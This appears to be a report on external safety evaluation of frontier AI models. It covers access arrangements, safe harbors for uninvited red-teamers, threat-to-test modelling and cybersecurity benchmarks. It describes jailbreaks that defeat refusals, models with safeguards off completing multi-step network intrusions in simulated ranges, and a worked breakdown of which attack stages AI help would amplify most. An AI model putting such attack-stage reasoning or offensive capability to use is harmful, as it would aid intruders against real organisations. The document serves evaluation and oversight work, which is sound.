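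A developer that publishes only the first score can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. Charnock and colleagues also raise this problem. They add that refusals sometimes come from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, so evaluators should see the prompt too.

### The three Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it. They believe the levels match three standards in the EU code, although the code can be read in other ways.

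| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, versions from different stages of training, a safeguards-off version, the chain of thought, and control over filters | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, and direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, the system prompt, the developer's statements about its own tests, and a description of the safeguards | Settings for tools and data access, and detailed test methods | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and the thresholds at which filters act |
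| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |
| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without much added security risk. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, even about part of AL1. It says only that a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" in some assessments.

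People also use the labels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, not AL1. Its AL3 also includes full access to the weights, which Charnock and colleagues do not list. An evaluator promised "AL1 access" may therefore get less than it expects, so a contract is safer if it names each item.

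### Time, versions and information

Many outside evaluators have had much less time than the table suggests. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, roughly a quarter of the 20 business days that the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week. These periods were too short to meet AL1. METR had more time with GPT-5, which it received four weeks, or about 20 business days, before release. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch.

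Evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks and try familiar attacks, but they usually cannot design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat a run that went wrong. A model can fail a task because of a fault in the testing software, and an evaluator with no time to investigate may mistake the fault for a lack of ability. Developers have to supervise longer tests, however, and may have to delay a release for them. Some developers now accept much longer tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months.

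The usefulness of a test also depends on which version of the model evaluators receive. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different stages of training. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Their results applied to the released model but came too late to help with problems that arose earlier. Testing an earlier checkpoint leaves more time, but the model may change so much before release that the results no longer apply. An evaluator could reduce both problems by starting early and repeating the most important tests on the final version. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks whether the tested version differed from the released one and whether any earlier results went unreported.

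Developers have revealed little about how they train their models. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires. More detail would help evaluators decide what to test. If a developer had removed virology papers from the training data, for example, evaluators could check whether fine-tuning restored the missing knowledge. Developers have been more open about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with details of known weaknesses, so the testers could look for others.

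Evaluators also want to know whether the developer's own tests agree with theirs. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance was more useful than no information, but METR would have needed the underlying records to verify it. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew in January 2026, outsiders had learned about companies' private information only through a limited set of documents, one staff interview and private assurances on specific points.

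### Why developers limit access

Developers have several reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. A malicious evaluator could use a safeguards-off model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a list of successful jailbreaks. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for keeping some information from the public, namely that it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, as details of computing and training are. Anthropic's solution is to show selected evaluators more than it publishes.

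To map these dangers systematically, Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Their Access–Risk Matrix lists types of access, such as querying a model or changing its weights, and rates how much each contributes to dangers such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm and an attack would be much harder without it. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type, with high ratings for tampering, jailbreaks, real-world misuse and access that continues after it should have ended. Even ordinary queries get a high rating for jailbreaks.

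The ratings are expert judgments, and the paper acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access evaluators get. The most relevant real case is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and its weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a strong argument against handing out copies of a model, but a weaker one against letting evaluators work on the developer's own servers, where the weights never leave the company. Most of the paper's other examples did not involve evaluators. One concerns a former Google employee whom American prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets.

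To reduce the risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend measures that are already common in cybersecurity:

- evaluators work in secure environments from which they cannot export the weights;
- passwords and other credentials expire automatically when the test ends;
- developers check an evaluator's security, and the parties screen its staff, before granting access;
- contracts require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and to report dangerous discoveries to the developer within a set number of hours.

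Developers would be responsible for all the technical measures and would share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators. Hurel and colleagues also want the field to agree on common terms, set shared standards for granting and ending access, and exchange information about security incidents so that it can correct the matrix. Strict security requirements could favor large contractors, because a small nonprofit may struggle to pay for them.

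Staff time is another obstacle, because someone at the developer has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Technical tools that let outsiders examine a model without seeing its confidential details may eventually help, but they are still cumbersome and inefficient for large computations.

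The Frontier Model Forum's remedy is to give assessors only the minimum information they need, after they have shown that they can protect it. This is a sensible security rule, but it leaves open who decides what an assessor needs. If the developer decides, it can withhold the evidence most likely to embarrass it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting evaluators set out their needs in a written plan before testing. An oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator could make binding decisions if the company objected. If information was still missing, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence for a conclusion, so a company could not get a favorable result by withholding information. The proposal would give evaluators much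 more power than they have now, but it depends on institutions that mostly do not exist yet.

### Testing without an invitation

Many researchers test models without an agreement with the developer. They open an account and look for flaws in the public product. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many discoveries by outside researchers, including that some safeguards failed in less common languages and that customers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's fine-tuning service.

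When Longpre and colleagues wrote, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited much third-party evaluation. These terms were meant to stop malicious users, but companies could also use them to close a researcher's account or sue. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, which makes image generators, but withheld most of the details to protect them. Readers therefore cannot judge how many suspensions were justified. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing images. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

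The legal danger comes mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer system without permission, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who bypass technical protections. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute software security researchers for good-faith work, but according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, people who study the safety of AI models lack comparable protection. Longpre and colleagues report that fear of punishment may also lead some researchers to choose milder attacks or share their findings only with friends, although this evidence comes from informal conversations.

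Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for such work, and it would offer an appeal if it did so by mistake. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, although Meta's and Anthropic's policies gave the companies that role at the time. The promises would not protect anyone from criminal charges.

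A promise not to sue researchers is easier to keep than a promise not to suspend their accounts, because a court can examine afterwards how a researcher behaved. A company that sees an account asking for help with a weapon has to act before it knows whether the user is a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would reduce the companies' control over who tests their products, but researchers without connections might still be left out. A safe harbor would also not provide deeper access, so uninvited testers still could not measure what a model can do without its safeguards.

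OpenAI widened its own legal protections after seeing an early draft of the proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS also noted that few companies had kept a promise they made at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting software flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and the largest developers have kept more control over their own programs, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects the members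 of its testing network and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers to notify it before they disclose a security flaw so it can coordinate the timing.

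## Turning a threat into something measurable

An evaluator with full access to a model still has to decide what to test. A worry such as "AI could help criminals attack companies" is too vague to test, so evaluators narrow it to a task a model can pass or fail. They start from the threat model and look for the step where attackers currently get stuck. Then they choose a task that represents that step, decide whose performance to compare the model with, and write down what score would change a decision.

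### From an attacker to a task

The choice of attacker matters because advice that is useless to an intelligence agency might be very useful to an amateur. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much AI would help a criminal group that sends deceptive emails to a large American company, installs malicious software, and steals data or demands a ransom. Although this scenario is more precise than most descriptions of AI risk, the experts still wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how skilled the group was at using AI, and how much time it had.

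Cybersecurity has ready-made lists of the steps in an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, for example, sorts methods that attackers have used in real incidents into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), no equivalent exists for CBRN weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Evaluators in those fields have to write their own lists, and two teams may divide the same threat differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

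Evaluators need evidence about real attacks to find the step where attackers now fail. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to pick seven typical kinds of attack. They then studied records of break-ins and asked experts to compare how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes. They argue that AI is most dangerous where it makes a demanding stage easy. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for instance, can take an expert months.

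The team chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges to represent the difficult stages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. They noticed that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often neglected other stages where AI might help, such as gathering information about a target or staying hidden. An evaluator who started from the available tests rather than from the attack could easily have missed this gap.

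The right baseline depends on the attacker too. If the worry is about amateurs, the evaluator needs to know how amateurs do with only a search engine. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a report that lacked a suitable baseline. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the rest. One of these comparisons is imperfect because the humans took a harder version of the test.

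### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal a company's data and demand a ransom. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Chance of success | Overall chance if this step always succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose and research a target | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 2. Get into the network | 0.4 | 3.0% |
| 3. Take control of the main servers | 0.2 | 6.0% |
| 4. Copy the data unnoticed | 0.6 | 2.0% |
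| 5. Collect the ransom | 0.5 | 2.4% |

The group has to complete every step, so its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.2%. If an AI model raises its chance of taking control of the servers from 0.2 to 0.6, the overall chance triples to 3.6%. If the model instead makes the group certain to find a good target, the overall chance only doubles, to 2.4%, even though a perfect score on a test of choosing targets might look more alarming.

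If attackers already have a chance *p* of completing a step, help with that step can multiply their overall chance of success by at most 1/*p*, so help with easy steps adds little. An evaluator who can run only one test should therefore test the step attackers are least likely to complete, which here is taking control of the servers.

Even that test can miss a danger. If the model increased each of the five chances by a fifth, the chance of taking control would rise only from 0.2 to 0.24, and a test might not detect the difference. But the overall chance would rise to about 3.0%, two and a half times what it was.

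The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which is often wrong because a group that is good at one step is probably good at others. If two steps each succeed half the time, a group completes both 25% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if the same skill decides both. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by estimating the chance of each step for groups that have already completed the previous ones.

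Another assumption is that the group makes only one attempt. If it made ten independent attempts, each with a 1.2% chance of success, it would have about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying a single step can also change which step is hardest. If the group could try five times to take control of the servers before anyone noticed, its chance of succeeding at that step would be 67% without AI, and getting into the network would become the main obstacle.

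The calculation also leaves out substitutes. Suppose the group could hire a specialist who takes control of the servers half the time, regardless of whether the group's own attempt works. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 0.2 + 0.5 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.6, the same as with the AI model. An evaluator who overlooked this option would overstate how much the model adds.

### Deciding in advance what a score means

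Suppose a developer decides to strengthen its safeguards if the group's overall chance of success reaches 3%. The chances of the other four steps multiply to 0.06, so the overall chance reaches 3% when the chance of taking control of the servers reaches 0.5. Before testing, the evaluator could write down that a result of 0.5 or more means stronger safeguards are needed, a result below 0.3 means they are not, and anything in between means more testing is needed.

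*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The paper recommends that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because they are easier to check. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a release by themselves.

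The main reason to choose the number in advance is that people who have already seen a score may find reasons to call it acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds can discourage this, although they also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

Developers have often not said what test results would change their conclusions. STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks what results would rule a danger in or out, what would prove the report's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer registered this beforehand. Reed and colleagues applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which stated concretely what would prove its conclusions wrong. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives a similar example from cybersecurity. OpenAI said its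 models could not solve enough professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say how many would be enough.

A threshold chosen in advance still needs a justification. Anthropic set one of fivefold uplift for a trial of Claude Opus 4, but *AI and biological risk*, a forecasting article, notes that the threshold's origin is unclear. Developers also need a rule for inconclusive results. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as Ho and Berg (2025) describe in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

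### Construct validity

Even a well-chosen threshold is useless if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. In the ransom example, the evaluator wants to know whether the model would help criminals take control of a real company's servers, but may have tested it on a puzzle with one known solution. If the puzzle takes different skills from a real attack, the score is weak evidence about the threat.

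*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics questions, to illustrate the problem. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer such questions, but weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models have also done noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some were trained on the originals.

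To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dating from 2018 to 2024. After automated screening and a manual check, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Other findings help explain why the scores are hard to interpret:

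- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of these definitions were contested;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- 32.4% compared models with humans;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Nearly every paper had a weakness. The 53.4% figure may overstate good practice, since it counts every paper that argued for its benchmark's validity, however weak the argument. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialist journals, which include many of the tests for dangerous abilities. It therefore shows that weak practices are common in the field, but not how good any particular cybersecurity or biology test is.

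Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers precisely define the ability they want to measure, separately test any other skills the tasks require, choose a representative set of tasks, and examine why models fail. For example, if a model fails a hacking test because it formatted its answer incorrectly, the low score is not evidence that it cannot hack.

### What funders look for in a test

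Anthropic drew up its ten principles for the 2024 call for new tests from its own trial and error. A good evaluation should:

1. be difficult enough to measure dangerous or expert-level abilities;
2. use material that is not in the model's training data;
3. run efficiently, with automation where possible;
4. contain many questions or tasks, preferably thousands;
5. involve experts in the subject;
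6. go beyond multiple-choice questions;
7. compare the model with human experts;
8. come with good documentation, so that others can repeat it;
9. start with a few tasks and grow after its makers have read the model's answers;
10. rest on a realistic threat model, so that a high score would convince experts that a major incident was possible.

Some of these principles are hard to combine. A computer can grade 10,000 multiple-choice answers quickly, but multiple-choice questions don't resemble the tasks criminals face. A realistic exercise might take an expert several days, so evaluators can run only a few, and luck affects the score more. Detailed documentation helps other researchers repeat a test but increases the risk of contamination. Anthropic acknowledges part of this conflict by accepting small tests if their quality is high.

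The last principle is the hardest to satisfy. Anthropic admits that when models did well on a test, experts usually decided that the result was not enough to worry them. The experts may have discovered that the test had poor construct validity, or they may be moving the threshold whenever a model reaches it. Outsiders can tell which more easily if the experts say beforehand what result would worry them, and why.

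Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks was stricter about realism. It focused on AI agents and global catastrophe, and required construct validity, difficulty and good scientific practice. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that are bottlenecks in a threat model and resemble professionals' work. A high score should require a model to work out the necessary subtasks and combine them without help. The tasks would probably need to challenge the world's best experts and take them days or more. Unlike Anthropic, Open Philanthropy did not ask for large numbers of tasks, and it treated human baselines as a bonus.

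Evaluators need both easy and very hard tests to detect danger as well as rule it out. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the ability being tested, but passing proves little. Passing a very hard test is evidence of danger, but failing one doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model that cannot carry out a whole attack alone may still help a person through the one step that was stopping them. For the same reason, a test of agents working alone cannot replace a study of people using the model.

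One commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement argued that benchmarks like those it cited as useful cannot support any decision. The announcement's author replied that they are useful but imperfect evidence and would have to become harder and more robust before anyone relied on them. SecureBio takes a similar view in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, which ranks evaluations below studies of people doing real laboratory work but still includes them.

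### From scores to estimates of harm

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues consulted the experts as a pilot for converting benchmark scores into probabilities of real harm. The pilot covered a single step, creating and installing the malicious software. The researchers told the experts that the attacking group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They described five increasingly hard hacking challenges and asked what the chance would be if a model could solve each one. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges.

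Only seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded some answers because two experts had misread the question. The participants had also split into two discussion groups, which reached different conclusions. One group thought a model that solved such hard problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that solving neat puzzles was weak evidence that a model could help with the messy work of real attacks. Both groups had seen the same scores, so more puzzles of the same kind would not have settled their disagreement, which was about construct validity, or whether the puzzles measured the ability they were meant to measure.

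The full attempt followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the yearly damage as follows:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the steps, much as in the ransom example, but with each step's chance conditional on success in the one before. They took estimates for attacks without AI from reports on past attacks and had experts review them. Nine experts then estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks against smaller companies. Asking people about every scenario would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5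 play five cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

The models of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was consistently the most important, so a test that measures only the chance of success can miss a rise in the number of attackers. The estimated damage was considerably higher for a hypothetical model that could solve all the benchmark tasks. Given how far models have advanced since October 2025, that estimate is probably more relevant now.

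The results are fragile, however. In the scenario that both humans and Claude assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases, some more than ten times as large. Claude sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could solve harder tasks, although the instructions said that this model could solve all the easier ones too. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage, partly because Claude gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and left out some of the very high values. The researchers also assumed that attackers could get around the model's safeguards, and they did not model how defenders might respond. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

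Jackson and colleagues, including Murray and others who had worked on the cyberattack models, drew partly on a workshop with 22 experts to discuss objections to such estimates. They argue that most risk models treat their inputs as independent without good reason, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling the connections is difficult because their number grows quickly, from 10 possible pairs for five inputs to 45 for ten. Estimates also go out of date as attackers and defenders adapt, and a set of selected scenarios may leave out much of the total risk. An AI model used to judge the danger of another may also share its blind spots.

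The most serious objection is that nobody can check the estimates for catastrophes. Engineers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI disasters these models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and looking for results they share. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but show the same safeguard preventing the most, which would still help a developer decide what to do.

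Studies that directly measure how much AI helps people complete a step could replace some of the guesswork, and both teams led by Murray favor them. But these studies are expensive and can test only existing models. Some attackers can't be studied this way at all, because no evaluator can recruit a state's best hackers and watch them spy on a real target.

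## Building and checking cybersecurity tests

Hacking is one of the easier dangers to test because the whole attack takes place on computers. Evaluators can build a target, let a model attack it, and have a program check whether the attack worked. But they have had to keep building harder targets. AISI started by questioning chatbots in 2023, then moved to puzzles and later to simulated networks, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table lists the main designs, roughly from least to most realistic.

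| Design | What the model works on | How a program checks success | Human comparison | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A quiz, usually multiple-choice | Compares answers with a key | People who take the same quiz | The model knows the facts |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | A small system with a deliberate weakness | Looks for a hidden string, the flag | How long people took | The model can find and use a weakness in isolation |
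| Reproducing known flaws | An old version of real software | Runs the attack and looks for its effect | Usually none | The model can act on a flaw that someone else found |
| Finding new flaws | Real software with no planted weakness | Checks whether the model met a set goal, sometimes with an expert's help | Rewards that companies paid people for similar finds | The model can do original security research |
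| Cyber ranges | A simulated network of many machines | Counts the steps completed | An expert's estimated working time | The model can sustain a long attack |

### Questions and puzzles

Quizzes are easy to write and mark. CyberMetric, released in 2024, has 10,000 questions. Thirty people answered 80 of them, and the best models scored higher than the people did. However, a high score is only weak evidence of danger, because a model that can define an attack may be unable to carry one out.

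Capture-the-flag puzzles come from competitions in which teams race to break into small, deliberately flawed systems and retrieve a hidden flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions, covering six areas such as cryptography and web security. The model works on a virtual computer with standard security tools. It types a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. In one puzzle it also gets a copy of the target's files, with a dummy flag so that it can't pass just by searching them.

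Zhang and colleagues rated each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Other puzzle collections used points that organizers had assigned before the competition. The solve times were a good guide to which puzzles the models could solve. Without hints, no model solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight models tested, solved seven puzzles (17.5%) with one attempt at each. The times are an imperfect human baseline because an ordinary professional would probably be slower than the fastest of many teams, and times from different competitions are hard to compare.

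Most of the puzzles were too hard for the models of 2024, so Zhang and colleagues also divided them into smaller questions, such as which file contained the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview earned 46.8% of the available partial credit, the most of any model tested, but solved only 10% of the puzzles outright. Partial credit can therefore show progress before a model solves a whole puzzle.

Cybench is now saturated, as Anthropic's models had solved nearly all of it by early 2026. AISI's collection of 96 short tasks is nearly saturated too. AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons over time, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* These include 18 for people with technical training but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. The Decoder reported that all the leading models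 had solved the basic tasks by February 2026. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, partly because success rates without the limit are too high to measure progress.

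### Flaws in real software

CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2025, contains 1,507 flaws that people had already found and fixed in 188 software projects. The model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. It passes only if the input crashes the old version and not the fixed one, which makes it unlikely that the model triggered a different flaw. The best system initially passed 11.9% of the tests, and Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A pass shows that a model can trigger a flaw from its description, which is useful to criminals because many organizations are slow to install fixes for published flaws. The test does not measure whether a model can find the flaw itself or take control of a computer.

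ExploitBench tests the next stage, turning a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's Astra has scored 100% on it. British and American government testers jointly ran it on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes both CyberGym and ExploitBench as tests of finding novel vulnerabilities. But in ExploitBench and in CyberGym's main task, someone has already found the flaw, so a reader who relied on Anthropic's description would credit its models with an ability that these scores do not measure.

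BountyBench (2025), from the Stanford group that made Cybench, assigns dollar values to successful work. It uses 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. A model can try to find a flaw without help, or to exploit or repair one it has read about. In the first results, no AI system found more than 5% of the flaws unaided, while the best at repair fixed 90%, worth about $14,400.

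The dollar values give serious flaws more weight than trivial ones, but they can be misleading. Two systems each scored 5%, which is only two of the 40 flaws, yet one earned $1,350 and the other $2,400. The rewards also reflect what companies were willing to pay for a warning, not how much damage an attacker could have done.

FrontierCyber, made by the security firm Irregular, tests whether models can achieve set goals on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, while in others it can exploit a known one. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved an "elite" challenge, so the test can still measure improvement by stronger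 models. But both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not match what models find difficult. Failures are also harder to interpret than in tests with a planted weakness, because the software may contain no flaw that would achieve the goal.

### Simulated networks

A real attack requires many successful steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests understate the risk, but the failures it describes would make such tests overstate what a model can do in a real attack. Irregular instead tests models on complete scenarios based on attack trees, which map what an attacker needs before each step. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on these scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

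AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, but this is not a measured time. Three of AISI's ranges have produced the following results.

| Range | Design | Complete solutions |
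|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 with a newer version; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial control systems | Newer version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

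Counting steps gives evaluators more information than a pass or fail. In its first test, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But when a model stalls, AISI cannot always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. On Cooling Tower, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

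AISI consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in building Zero Energy, part of a series of harder ranges, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra might also have succeeded 12 times, but an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

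The models had their safeguards off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, but the gap between models is still large. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, as The Decoder reported, but it never solved Zero Energy. An evaluator with only The Last Ones, the easier range, could not have seen how much Sol's successors improved. The newest models now solve Zero Energy every time, so it cannot measure further progress either.

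### Checking that a test works

An impossible task lowers a model's score and makes it look safer than it is. Many published capture-the-flag puzzles no longer run or cannot be solved as supplied, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each of the 40 puzzles in their test. An automated check reruns the scripts to confirm that every puzzle can still be solved, and another program checks that the target machines are online.

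Testers can still find faults in a benchmark after its release. CVE-Bench, from 2025, tests whether models can exploit 40 known critical flaws in web applications. Its makers later helped write a checklist for agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025). When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, they found that models could pass its checks without carrying out a real attack. Fixing such problems reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

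A model can also benefit from another model's work. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using a different model's earlier progress against the same target. RAND sees this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired. It is also a reason for evaluators to reset the target completely before each run, since otherwise a model's score depends partly on what an earlier one left behind.

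The most important thing missing from many tests is a defender. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, AISI's ranges had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real intruder who triggered dozens of alerts might lose access within minutes, but a model in the range could carry on and receive full marks. AISI therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. RAND wants tests to include active defenders. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but nobody monitored the network during the test.

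### Tests that reached real systems

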